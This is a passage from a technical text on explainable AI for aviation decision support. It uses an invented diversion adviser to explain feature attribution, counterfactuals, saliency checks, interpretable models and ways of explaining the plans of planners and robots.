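By that account, the proposal still distinguishes explanations for users from explanations for engineers and investigators. Remote oversight matters most for a specification because the alert is the user's first source of information. With delegated oversight, no person is watching, so the explanations would have to serve the people who design the overseeing system and those who investigate its failures.

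### What an explanation can contain

EASA suggests six kinds of content under EXP-12 and wants explanations to include a level of confidence where users need it. Known limits and omissions should have separate entries, because people don't reliably notice what is missing from a list of what went into a decision.

Knowing the system's *goal* lets users check whether it matches their own. For example, a crew may want the quickest medical help while the adviser looks for the nearest airport within its limits. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two small studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that referred to the purpose of a behavior. In one of the studies, this may have been because those explanations were longer and more detailed than the alternatives.

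The *training context and assumptions* let users judge whether the present case resembles the ones the system learned from. For example, a crew flying in winter should treat the adviser with more caution if its training data came mostly from summer. Few people could make that comparison during a diversion, so this information is mainly for the classroom.

*Reasoning steps and weights* let users look for a faulty step. Steps are generally easier to use than weights. If the display gave the crosswind a weight of 0.6 and the runway length 0.2, the crew would learn which mattered more, but not whether 34 knots was too much. Fennedy and colleagues report that controllers similarly objected to charts showing how much each factor contributed to a predicted take-off delay, because the charts did not convey the factors' operational relevance.

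Listing the *contextual factors* that the system used lets users compare them with what they know about the situation. If the adviser lists wind, runway length and fuel, a captain who has just heard that B is short of fire crews can see that the advice did not take the shortage into account.

Stating the *trade-offs* lets users object to a priority even when they accept all the facts. The invented adviser recommends nine more minutes of flying to stay within the wind limit, and few pilots would object to that. If it instead recommended B because the airline has a maintenance base there, the crew could reasonably overrule it, but only if they could tell that the reason was economic rather than a safety concern they would respect.

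Knowing the *sources of the data and their age* lets users decide what to check. EASA gives the example of two pilots who take their weather from different sources. Unless each knows which source the other used, they may argue about the decision without realising that their data differ. Age matters as much as source, since a forecast from even the best service may be two hours old.

Knowing the system's *confidence* lets users apply a rule such as the adviser's 90 percent threshold. Knowing its *known limits* lets them recognize when not to rely on it at all. Knowing *what the system left out* lets them supply it themselves. The adviser never considers hospitals, which a pilot can learn in advance. It may also leave out a particular airport on a particular day because the runway there is too short for it to assess, and the pilot has to see that on the screen.

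That difference helps decide where each item on the list should go. Facts that vary between flights belong on the display, while facts that are the same on every flight belong in training, and perhaps on a checklist, because people stop reading a line that never changes. Guidance from the University of York assigns local explanations to end users and global ones mainly to developers. That division is reasonable for what the screen shows during a flight, but crews also need to learn the adviser's general limits in training.

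### Contrast, selection and what they can hide

Even a well-chosen list is too long to take in within ten seconds, so somebody has to select from it. Tim Miller's influential *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019) reviews what philosophy, psychology and cognitive science have found about how people make this selection.

Miller's first finding is that explanations are *contrastive*. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they don't mention the alternative, which Miller calls the *foil*. Second, people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes, and their selection is subject to bias. Miller also found that the most probable explanation isn't always the best one for a person, and that statistical generalizations don't satisfy people unless a cause comes with them. A pilot who was told "Most of our flights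 divert to B" would still ask why. Finally, explanation is a social exchange between someone who explains and someone who wants to know, and it depends on what the second person already believes.

An explanation is easier to give when the question is why one thing happened instead of another. *Explainable AI* (2017) repeats the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that answering such a contrastive question requires knowing only the difference between the two cases. The answer can be complete even if nobody knows all the causes. In an example from Luckcuck and colleagues, an operator asks why their robot rover went to waypoint C instead of B, and the answer is that its sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B. The rover could add a picture so that the operator can check whether the obstacle is real.

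*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks that traditional theories could account for them even if they were. His objection matters little on a flight deck, because a pilot considering two airports wants to know why the adviser recommends one over the other.

A more practical difficulty is that the system may use the wrong foil. The adviser might explain why it chose B rather than A, the nearest airport, when the captain is wondering about C or about circling until the destination reopens. EXP-16 helps if "on request" lets the captain name another option.

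A contrastive explanation can be dangerous because it leaves out facts that apply to both options. Thunderstorms are approaching both A and B, so they don't help explain why B is better than A, and a perfectly faithful contrastive explanation would omit them. The crew would read about the crosswind, look at the fuel, and conclude that they had 23 minutes to decide when they had 18. Making the adviser more accurate wouldn't fix this, because the omission follows from the form of the question.

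Selecting factors by importance can do the same, because a factor that had little influence on the choice may still have serious consequences. If every airport within range has a wet runway, the water hardly affects how the airports are ranked, but it will affect the landing at whichever one the crew chooses.

Designers can solve this problem by separating the reasons for a choice from the facts users need to carry it out safely. They can select the reasons as Miller describes, by contrasting the choice with the alternative users most likely had in mind. They need a fixed list of the other facts, drawn from the analysis of errors, and the system should display each item whenever it applies, whether or not it explains the choice. The list has to be short, because a crew that saw six warnings on every flight would soon ignore them all.

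Miller later went further and argued for hypothesis-driven decision support in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system would present evidence for and against the options the user is considering, instead of recommending one and defending it. The captain would then see the storms at B as evidence against B. This evidence would also take longer to read, which is a serious objection if the crew has ten seconds but a weaker one if it has ten minutes.

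### A specification for the diversion adviser

The table sets out what the invented adviser should tell the crew. It assumes a third airport, C, 24 minutes away, with a 1,900-meter runway that is too short for the adviser to assess.

| Part of the specification | The invented adviser |
|---|---|
| Output and authority | A recommended diversion airport; Level 1B |
| Users and decision | Both pilots, who decide where to land |
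| Time | 18 minutes to decide; up to 10 seconds of attention at first |
| Errors to prevent | Landing at A above the wind limit; flying to B because of an outdated forecast; reaching B after the storms |
| Taught before the flight | The adviser's goal, its training data, its operating domain, and its lack of data on medical needs |
| On the checklist | "Any need the adviser doesn't cover?" |
| Always displayed | The airport and flying time; why the nearest airport was rejected; the age of the data behind that reason |
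| Displayed whenever true | Dangerous weather due at the recommended airport; a wet runway there; less than 15 minutes of fuel above the reserve on landing |
| On request | The other airports, what would change the recommendation, data sources, confidence and omissions |
| If the recommendation changes | The new airport and the fact that changed |
| After the flight | A log of inputs, recommendations and messages, for reports and investigations |
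| Validity | Changing a stated reason in a test, and nothing else, changes the recommendation as the message implies |

For a crew under high workload, the display would read:

> B, 27 min. A: crosswind 34 kt, limit 30, forecast 80 min old. Storms at B in 45 min.

That message has 19 words and figures and takes about six seconds at 200 words per minute. The first part is the recommendation, the second is the contrast with A, and the last comes from the fixed list. The message leaves out fuel because the aircraft would land at B with 23 minutes' worth above the reserve. It also leaves out C, although C is closer than B. That omission is a drawback of keeping the message short, and it is acceptable only if pilots have learned that the adviser never assesses runways as short as C's.

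The fuller version, on request, would read:

> B is the nearest assessed airport within all limits. The aircraft would arrive in 27 minutes with 53 minutes of fuel left, above the 30-minute reserve. Storms are forecast to reach B in 45 minutes, so the aircraft must turn within 18 minutes to arrive before them. A is 18 minutes away but was rejected because its forecast crosswind is 34 knots and the limit is 30. That forecast is 80 minutes old, and no live wind reading is available. A becomes the choice if the crosswind is 30 knots or less. C is 24 minutes away and was not assessed because its runway is 1,900 m long and the minimum is 2,000 m. Confidence is 94 percent. Medical needs were not considered.

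At the same pace this takes about 22 seconds, well within the minute that Venditti and colleagues allow for their third layer. Reading speed is only a rough guide, since a pilot may read all of it but understand only half. The most useful words may be "no live wind", because they give the crew a reason to call the tower at A, whose report could reverse the recommendation.

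## Explaining the advice of a predictive model, and checking the explanation against the model

If the invented adviser follows written rules, its advice is easy to explain because the software can print the rule that excluded airport A. Suppose instead that a trained model scores how much better B is than A, and the adviser recommends B when the score is above 0.50. No written rule gives the reason for that recommendation, so the developer needs a method for extracting the reason from the model and evidence that the method works.

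In objective EXP-03, EASA asks developers to document their explanation methods but doesn't prescribe any. The examples it mentions, such as saliency maps, mostly suit models that process images. The methods below are for models that classify, score or rank. Explaining a robot's sequence of actions or a language model's answer requires different methods.

### Giving each input a share of the score

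*Feature attribution* gives each input a number for its contribution to an output. A British and American standard for machine learning in medical devices calls for such weightings where possible, according to *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a report by the UK's medical devices regulator, the MHRA. SHAP, a popular method, calculates these weightings from the Shapley value, a way of dividing a payoff among players in game theory.

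Let v(S) be the model's score when it receives the real values of the inputs in a set S and typical values for all the others. If there are n inputs, the contribution of input i is

> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of adding the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the score when i is added to S. The contribution of i is therefore the average change in the score from adding i, over all orders.

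Suppose the model has two inputs, the crosswind at A and the length of A's runway. The score is 0.30 with neither, 0.60 with the crosswind alone, 0.40 with the runway length alone and 0.80 with both. Adding the crosswind first raises the score by 0.30, and adding it second raises it by 0.40, so its contribution is the average, 0.35. Runway length raises the score by 0.10 when added first and 0.20 when added second, so its contribution is 0.15. The two contributions add up to the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.80.

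From the Shapley values, a crew can learn that the crosswind mattered more than twice as much as the runway, but not what would happen if the wind dropped. If the crosswind returned to its typical value, the score would fall from 0.80 to 0.40, and the adviser would switch to A. The crosswind's Shapley value is smaller than this 0.40 drop because the two inputs together add 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula splits that extra 0.10 equally between them.

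Correlated inputs can badly distort the result. Suppose the model receives crosswind forecasts from two services that always agree, and it needs only one of them. The formula now gives 0.17 to each forecast and 0.17 to runway length, so the crosswind no longer stands out, even though the model behaves exactly as before. Treating the two forecasts as a single input restores the original figures, but the developer has to know that they belong together.

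LIME, another common method, approximates the model near a single case. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) describes the procedure. The software makes many altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple, usually linear, model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original case. The coefficients are slopes, such as the change in the score per knot of crosswind.

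It is difficult to decide what counts as near. If the adviser's model has learned a sharp limit at 30 knots, and the copies have crosswinds between 31 and 37 knots, the score never changes. The slope is zero, and the crew would conclude that the crosswind doesn't matter. If the copies had crosswinds between 24 and 44 knots, the crosswind would look like the main reason for the advice.

For images, a *saliency map* highlights the pixels that most affect the model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. The developer of a camera-based landing system could use one to see whether the model responds to the runway or to a road beside it. But a map shows only which pixels matter, not how the model uses them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces maps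 for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog, and the two maps look essentially the same.

### Finding the smallest change that matters

A *counterfactual explanation* states the smallest change in the input that would have changed the output. Finding one means solving a minimization problem with a constraint:

> minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

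Here x is the actual input, x′ is an altered one, f gives the adviser's recommendation, and d measures the size of the change. In the diversion, lowering the crosswind at A from 34 knots to 30 would make the adviser choose A. Lengthening C's runway from 1,900 meters to 2,000 would also change the recommendation, because C is closer than B (assuming that it meets every other limit). To compare knots with meters, the developer can divide each change by the amount that input typically varies, say 10 knots and 500 meters:

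> d = |w′ − 34| / 10 + |r′ − 1,900| / 500

The wind change then counts as 0.4 and the runway change as only 0.2, so the formal solution is a longer runway at C, which doesn't help a crew with 18 minutes to decide. Adding the constraint r′ = 1,900 leaves w′ = 30, and the explanation becomes "A if the crosswind is 30 knots or less", which the crew can check with the tower.

Anyone who can run the adviser can verify this statement without seeing inside the model. It is faithful in a narrow sense, since it correctly reports one point where the recommendation changes, but it doesn't show what the adviser would do at 28 knots on a wet runway. The search may also lower the crosswind without lowering the gusts, although the two usually fall together. The answer is then true of the model but describes unlikely weather. Rudin adds that the smallest change can differ from person to person, and that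 counterfactuals don't help users bring in information the model never had.

### Showing similar past cases

Pilots and doctors often reason from experience, so past cases are a natural form of explanation. The simplest method finds the cases whose inputs are closest to those of the present case. A more elaborate method, *influence ranking*, estimates how much each training example affected the output.

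A crew might learn that 8 of the 10 most similar past diversions went to B and landed without trouble. But if the model favors B merely because most past diversions went there, these cases are examples of the same pattern the model learned, and the crew would mistake them for independent support. If the similarity measure includes correlated inputs such as crosswind and gusts, it counts the wind twice and may select flights with similar wind but very different runways.

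The cases shown on the screen may also have played no part in the model's calculation. Rudin describes a *prototype network* that avoids this problem. It classifies a photograph of a bird by comparing parts of the bird, such as the head and throat, with typical parts from training images and adding up the weighted similarities. The examples it displays are the ones it used to calculate the output.

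### Removing the inputs that supposedly mattered

If the crosswind was the main reason, removing it should change the score a lot. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the score falls when researchers remove the chosen inputs, and *sufficiency* is how far it falls when they keep only those inputs. A faithful explanation should have a high value for comprehensiveness and a low value for sufficiency.

In the two-input example, choosing the crosswind gives a comprehensiveness of 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.20, while choosing runway length gives 0.20 and 0.40. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so the crosswind is the better explanation on both measures. If the model has two identical wind forecasts, the measures give conflicting results. Removing one forecast changes nothing, because the model still has the other, so the forecast's comprehensiveness is zero and runway length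 looks like the better explanation. The forecast still has the better sufficiency, at 0.20 compared with 0.40 for runway length.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals are possible between any two of three common measures. The third, *infidelity*, compares the score changes that an attribution predicts with those that actually occur. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves some choices open, which developers have to justify by the setting in which people will use the explanation. For the invented adviser, the choice is set by the specification, which requires that changing a stated reason, and nothing else, change the recommendation as the message implies. The example with two forecasts shows that this wording should be amended so that the test changes all the inputs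 that record the same fact together.

Removing an input also requires replacing it with something. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs by replacing the pixels each method ranked as most important. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement, such as a single color, random noise or a local average. They proved that this happens even with a linear model, where replacing inputs with zeros favors one group of methods and replacing them with noise favors another. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and left a realistic image, though one they designed around the model came closer.

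A large fall in the score can therefore mean either that the input mattered or that the model's training data contained nothing like the altered case. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes training on inputs with parts missing a condition of faithfulness, because the test isn't valid without it. Few existing models have been trained this way.

Checking that the contributions add up to the output is easier, but it proves almost nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to add up pass this check automatically. The Shapley figures, for example, add up to 0.50 whether there is one wind forecast or two.

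### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether explanations of trained image classifiers depend on what the classifiers have learned. They replaced the classifiers' weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. The maps changed for plain gradients and for GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model.

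Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after much of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals. An analyst who looked only at the outline could have missed the change.

In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues trained models on shuffled labels. These models memorized the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. If a method gives the same map for such a model as for one trained on the correct labels, the map can't explain what the correctly trained model learned.

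Passing the weight-scrambling test is only weak evidence that an explanation reflects how the model works. A program that used the model's weights to seed a random number generator, and displayed the random numbers as a map, would pass. The test also doesn't show which of two correlated inputs the model relied on, since scrambling the weights disturbs the scores of both.

Even a method's failure on this check depends partly on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed the check. In a photograph of a single bird, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the bird because the image contains little else. The check is best used to reject a method for a particular task, with images from that task.

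### Planting a shortcut

Developers often want explanations to reveal *shortcuts*, which are accidental patterns that a model uses instead of the real evidence. They can test whether explanations do this by planting a shortcut in the training data. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a model to estimate bone age. They counted a model as relying on the tag only if adding it to other X-rays changed more than 85 percent of the predictions to "pre-puberty".

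They then compared the saliency maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 0.5 to 0.7 means moderate similarity. Four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But when the researchers ran a model that ignored the tag on the same tagged X-rays, the maps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A developer could easily have mistaken this second model for a faulty one. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the methods revealed it reliably.

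In one study, two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model, judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. Participants who were not warned about possible shortcuts did not conclusively reject the faulty models, whichever type of explanation they saw. Among those who were warned, only the group given concept-based explanations, which measure a model's response to a named feature such as stripes, rejected them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposed a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do so.

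A newer experiment suggests that false alarms are a more serious problem. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained classifiers on three sets of cat and dog photographs. In the first set, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The models trained on the first set learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, as shown by the fall in their area under the curve from 92 to 79 percent when it no longer indicated a dog. Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups of models. Its presence in the test image explained more than 45 percent of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, while its relationship to the animals in training explained at most 3 percent.

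Some highlighting of this kind can be faithful. If a wind sensor reads too high on hot days, a good model will use the temperature to correct the reading, so temperature will get a large contribution even though it doesn't by itself indicate which airport is better. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor*. Clark and colleagues considered suppression as an explanation, but it fit their results poorly, because models trained without watermarks produced similar maps.

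A planted shortcut can thus show that a method misses a known fault, and a control model can show that the method raises false alarms. A method that finds a bright watermark may still miss a subtle shortcut, or one strongly correlated with legitimate evidence. It may also need many cases, since *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that single maps may not reveal a shortcut even when the model uses it consistently. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) therefore uses statistical tests to compare the ranking of image regions across a whole dataset.

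Explanations that score concepts instead of pixels can have the same problem. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tested several methods of this kind. As a model relied more on a planted shortcut and its accuracy on clean images fell, the scores of the real concepts should have fallen too. For one method they rose instead, and their correlation with accuracy was −0.84 on photographs of faces. Explanations based on past cases may be more promising. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, traced predictions to particular regions of particular training images, and report that this exposed shortcuts that conventional attribution missed.

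### Comparing methods with each other and with known answers

When nobody knows the right explanation, agreement among several methods is not enough to establish it. The five methods in the watermark experiment agreed on explanations that had little to do with what the models had learned. Methods that use the same gradients or the same unrealistic replacement values can share the same errors, and correlated inputs can mislead all of them at once.

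Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The crosswind's contribution is 0.35 by the Shapley formula, 0.40 by removal and zero by a narrow linear approximation, and each figure is the correct answer to a different question. A large disagreement is still a useful warning that the developer hasn't settled which question the user is asking.

Lacking a right answer to check explanations against, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built small neural networks by hand so that they knew what each input did. Selbæk and Hammer tested whether they could reproduce a model's predictions on new data from the explanation alone. They tested SHAP, LIME and two methods that plot the model's output against each input, *partial dependence* and *accumulated local effects*.

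| Test | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding predictions on 13 real datasets (1 is perfect), Selbæk and Hammer | SHAP 0.80; accumulated local effects 0.71; partial dependence 0.70 | LIME 0.54 |
| Hand-built weighted sum (0 is perfect), Lee and colleagues | All methods, 0.005 or less | None |
| Hand-built model in which one input cancels another (0 is perfect), Lee and colleagues | Shapley sampling 0.06 | KernelSHAP 0.47; linear LIME 0.18 |
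| Hand-built model in which inputs interact (0 is perfect), Lee and colleagues | Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT 0.00 | KernelSHAP 0.13; linear LIME 0.10 |
| Distinguishing a learned watermark from an unlearned one, Clark and colleagues | None | Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation |

No method is the most accurate on every test. Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP both approximate Shapley values, yet their errors on canceling inputs differ by a factor of more than eight, so a developer who reports only using "SHAP" hasn't given enough detail. The software also affects accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that a popular library applied a step of DeepLIFT in the wrong place, and correcting it reduced the error on one test from 63 to zero.

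The known answers in the hand-built benchmark also depend on how it defines an input's true contribution. It mostly uses the effect of replacing the input with a reference value, usually zero. By that definition, the Shapley figure of 0.35 for the crosswind would count as an error, because removing the crosswind gives 0.40.

Correlation between inputs also changes how the methods rank in the rebuilding test. SHAP leads on real data, where inputs are correlated, but partial dependence does slightly better when they are independent. Selbæk and Hammer then damaged the explanations by shuffling each curve so that the effects no longer matched the input values. The rebuilt predictions became worse than guessing the model's average. Infidelity did not reliably detect the damage, and two measures that reward simplicity gave the damaged explanations better scores than the intact ones.

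### Using a model that people can read

Because of these difficulties, Rudin recommends that people making high-stakes decisions use models they can read directly, instead of relying on explanations of black boxes. Such models include short lists of rules, scoring systems that add up a few points, and prototype networks. An algorithm can search for a short rule list by minimizing the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, the algorithm keeps a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

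One algorithm used data from Broward County, Florida, to find three rules for predicting whether someone would be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that they are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that is widely used in US courts and takes more than 130 factors as input.

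Rudin argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even when it agrees, it may use different variables from the model. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the datasets Rudin has studied, so an approximation could predict arrests from race and closely match a model that doesn't use race. Rudin thinks that journalists at ProPublica relied on such an approximation when they wrongly concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

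Rudin calls the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for data whose inputs have a clear meaning. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1 percent, while being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions. Rudin also argues from theory that finite data often allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a large and varied set of them probably includes a simple one. MHRA's report, which is not formal policy, also calls the trade-off a myth.

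Even a small loss of accuracy can matter, though. Suppose a readable model has an area under the curve of 90.0 percent and a black box has 91.7. Out of 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the readable model would put 100 in the wrong order and the black box 83, so the readable model would make about 20 percent more mistakes. Whether that matters depends on the decision, and on whether people who can read the model correct more mistakes than it adds.

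*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) questions whether models called "readable" really are. It notes that researchers once treated attention scores, which show how strongly a network weights each word, as a built-in explanation, and that later studies found them unfaithful. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that Rudin's skepticism would also rule out the explanations that human experts give for their judgments. Scientists keep those explanations and test them, and the paper recommends doing the same for explanations of models. This is only partly reassuring, because the tests of model explanations have the gaps described above.

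The claim that an explanation "must be wrong" applies only to an explanation that is supposed to stand in for the whole model. "A if the crosswind is 30 knots or less" leaves out nearly everything about the adviser, but the developer can run the adviser to check whether the statement is true of this flight. A readable model also does not guarantee that users will notice its mistakes. The people who could see the formula for apartment prices were worse at correcting its errors.

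Still, Rudin's case is strongest for systems like the invented adviser, because pilots already understand inputs such as wind, fuel and runway length. The adviser's developer should try a short list of rules before training anything more complicated. Rudin suggests that organizations introducing a black box could be required to report how accurate a readable model would be, which would let an airline see what it gains by accepting the black box. A camera-based landing system takes only pixels as input. Prototype networks may help there, but its developer will probably still need saliency maps, and planted shortcuts to test them.

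## Explaining the actions of planners, robots and language-model agents

Feature attribution and similar methods explain an output by the inputs that produced it. An action is usually harder to explain because it is one step in a sequence, and the reason for it may lie elsewhere in that sequence. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) gives an example from an electricity network. Planning software reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon, before anything required it, because demand during the evening peak would be too high for anyone to reconfigure the network. An operator who saw only Shapley values for the afternoon's load would not have learned why the software had acted.

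The reason can also be a rule that isn't apparent from the situation, such as a minimum distance between a robot and a drum of nuclear waste. And users often ask why something did *not* happen, so there is no output to explain. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans from three settings and collected 168 questions. All but 11 began with "why", and in about 90 percent people asked why the plan did one thing rather than another. In the most common type, with 75 questions, they asked why the plan included a certain action. It is a poor answer to say that the action brings the goal closer, because that is true of nearly every action in a working plan.

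### Planning again with the user's alternative

A *planner* is software that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, using a model of the possible actions and the conditions and effects of each. Fox and colleagues propose answering "why not do it my way?" by trying the user's way. The software follows the plan up to the point where the user disagrees, inserts the user's action, plans the rest again and compares the two plans. If the new plan only undoes the user's action and returns to the original plan, the software can report how much worse the detour makes the plan.

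In one worked example, two rovers must collect a rock sample, a soil sample and a photograph, and transmit the results. In the original plan, Rover 0 takes the rock sample and the mission lasts 53 time units. A user asks why Rover 1 didn't take the rock sample. When the software rules out Rover 0 for that task, the planner assigns all the work to Rover 1, and the mission lasts 63 time units.

The user now knows that the alternative takes ten units longer, but may wonder why Rover 0 is idle. When Fox and colleagues required the planner to use Rover 0 for something, it added a pointless drive. When they required Rover 0 to achieve a goal other than the rock sample, the planner found no plan. In the model, Rover 0 can't reach the soil, and only Rover 1 has a camera that suits the photograph. Those two facts explain all of this, and stating them would have been quicker than planning three more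 times, so designers shouldn't treat a comparison of plans as a complete explanation.

The comparison is more useful when the user wants to know what they would lose by choosing an alternative. In the invented diversion, the captain might ask why the aircraft should turn toward B now instead of circling for 20 minutes in case the wind at A drops. If the plan had to include that wait, the aircraft would reach B after 47 minutes, two minutes after the storms arrive. A and C are still outside the limits, so no acceptable plan would remain. With a 10-minute wait, the aircraft would reach B after 37 minutes, 8 minutes ahead of the storms instead of 18. The captain can then decide whether a chance of landing at A is worth losing those 10 minutes.

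Krarup and colleagues built software that repeats this process as often as the user likes. The user chooses a question, and the software turns it into a constraint, plans again and shows the two plans side by side with the differences highlighted. In a test with randomly generated questions, the median extra planning time was under four seconds for every problem. But one question added almost two minutes, and for some questions the planner found no plan in the time allowed.

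The planner may also search less successfully for the user's version than for its own, which would make the user's idea look worse than it is. Failure to find any plan is even weaker evidence against the user's idea because, as Fox and colleagues point out, planners are typically bad at proving that no plan exists. A display for a crew should therefore distinguish "impossible" from "not found in ten seconds".

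Users also need an explanation when a plan has to change midway. The software can keep a list of the facts on which the remaining steps depend and raise an alert when one stops being true. In an example from Fox and colleagues, an underwater vehicle detected at time 215, during an inspection, that two points on its route were not connected. It was not due to travel between them until time 401. The alert identified the changed fact and the step that would fail. The list doesn't cover delays, which need a separate check of whether the later steps can still happen on time.

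### Correcting a mistaken assumption

Comparing plans won't settle a disagreement about what the actions do. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) discusses the Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple. Its plan is to pick up a block, tuck in its arm, drive and put the block down. A person who doesn't know about this danger will think tucking the arm is unnecessary. The explanation corrects a single assumption by telling the person that driving requires a tucked arm.

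The method is called *model reconciliation*. Let H be the person's model of the task, π the robot's plan and E a set of corrections, each of which brings H into line with the robot's model on one point. The software looks for the smallest E for which

> cost of π in (H + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (H + E)

The search starts with the person's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, until the robot's plan is the best one in the corrected model.

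The smallest correction may not be enough once the person learns more about the robot. If they later learn that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will look wrong again, because it has no step for lowering the torso and they don't know that tucking the arm lowers it too. A longer explanation that included both facts would still be enough whatever else the person learned about the robot. For a crew that uses the same system every day, the longer version is probably worth teaching in the classroom.

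The method requires the software to have a copy of the user's model, and Chakraborti and colleagues assume that it does. They also assume that the user can work out the best plan as well as the planner can. The search quickly becomes slow as the number of differences between the models grows. On one test problem, it took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

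The method also assumes that the robot's model is correct. In the invented diversion, it would tell the crew that the crosswind at A is 34 knots even if the tower had just told them it was 20. A safe version would also have to let users correct the system.

In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people explain plans this way themselves. Students played a search-and-rescue robot and justified its route to a teammate with an outdated map. The 12 students given no length limit mostly marked every difference between the maps, while the 10 asked to use as little information as possible mostly marked only the smallest set sufficient to justify the route. Many participants also added written comments, which suggests that they didn't think map corrections were enough.

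Several sets of corrections can be equally small, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users don't value them equally. Counting corrections therefore can't replace asking users which ones they need.

### A log for what happened and a dry run for what did not

The rover that Luckcuck and colleagues designed for a nuclear waste store gets its explanations from the program that makes its main decisions, a *belief-desire-intention agent*. The agent stores statements about the world (beliefs), long-term goals (desires) and the goals it is currently pursuing (intentions), and uses them to choose from plans that people wrote in advance. All the rover's information passes through the agent, where a second program, the explainer, records it.

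To answer why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, the explainer works backward through the log. It traces the change of plan to the rule against collisions and the belief that an obstacle lay on the way to B, then traces that belief to a sensor reading.

Answers from such a log can cite a belief or a goal. In *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) give the example of a boy who opens a window, either because he believes someone is outside or because he wants to see who it is. The operator in the waste store probably already knows the rover's goal and needs to be told its belief, because the belief could be wrong. Sado and colleagues add that not everything in a log helps to explain an action, so the designer still has to choose what to include.

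If the inspector asks why the rover can't go to a point beside a storage drum, the log won't contain the answer, because the rover never tried to go there. The answer comes from a *dry run*, in which the agent reasons through the instruction while the rover stays where it is. Developers would probably have to modify an ordinary agent to do this, because its reasoning normally runs only when it is about to act.

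If the log is complete, both answers are faithful to the decision, because the rover selects its plan using the recorded beliefs and rules. The answers can still include a false belief, such as when the vision software has misclassified a shadow as an obstacle. If part of the rover acted without reporting to the central program, the log would contain no record with which to explain that action.

### Splitting up the reward

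A robot trained by reinforcement learning may have no written plans to log. It learns a *policy*, which assigns an action to each situation. Many such systems estimate the total future reward of taking action a in situation s, written Q(s, a), and choose the action with the highest estimate. The estimates show which action ranks highest but not why.

*Reward decomposition* makes the estimate more informative. Before training, the developer divides the reward into types that people can understand, and the system learns a separate estimate for each type c:

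> Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Suppose the invented adviser had learned to choose airports this way, with penalties for wind at landing and for flying time.

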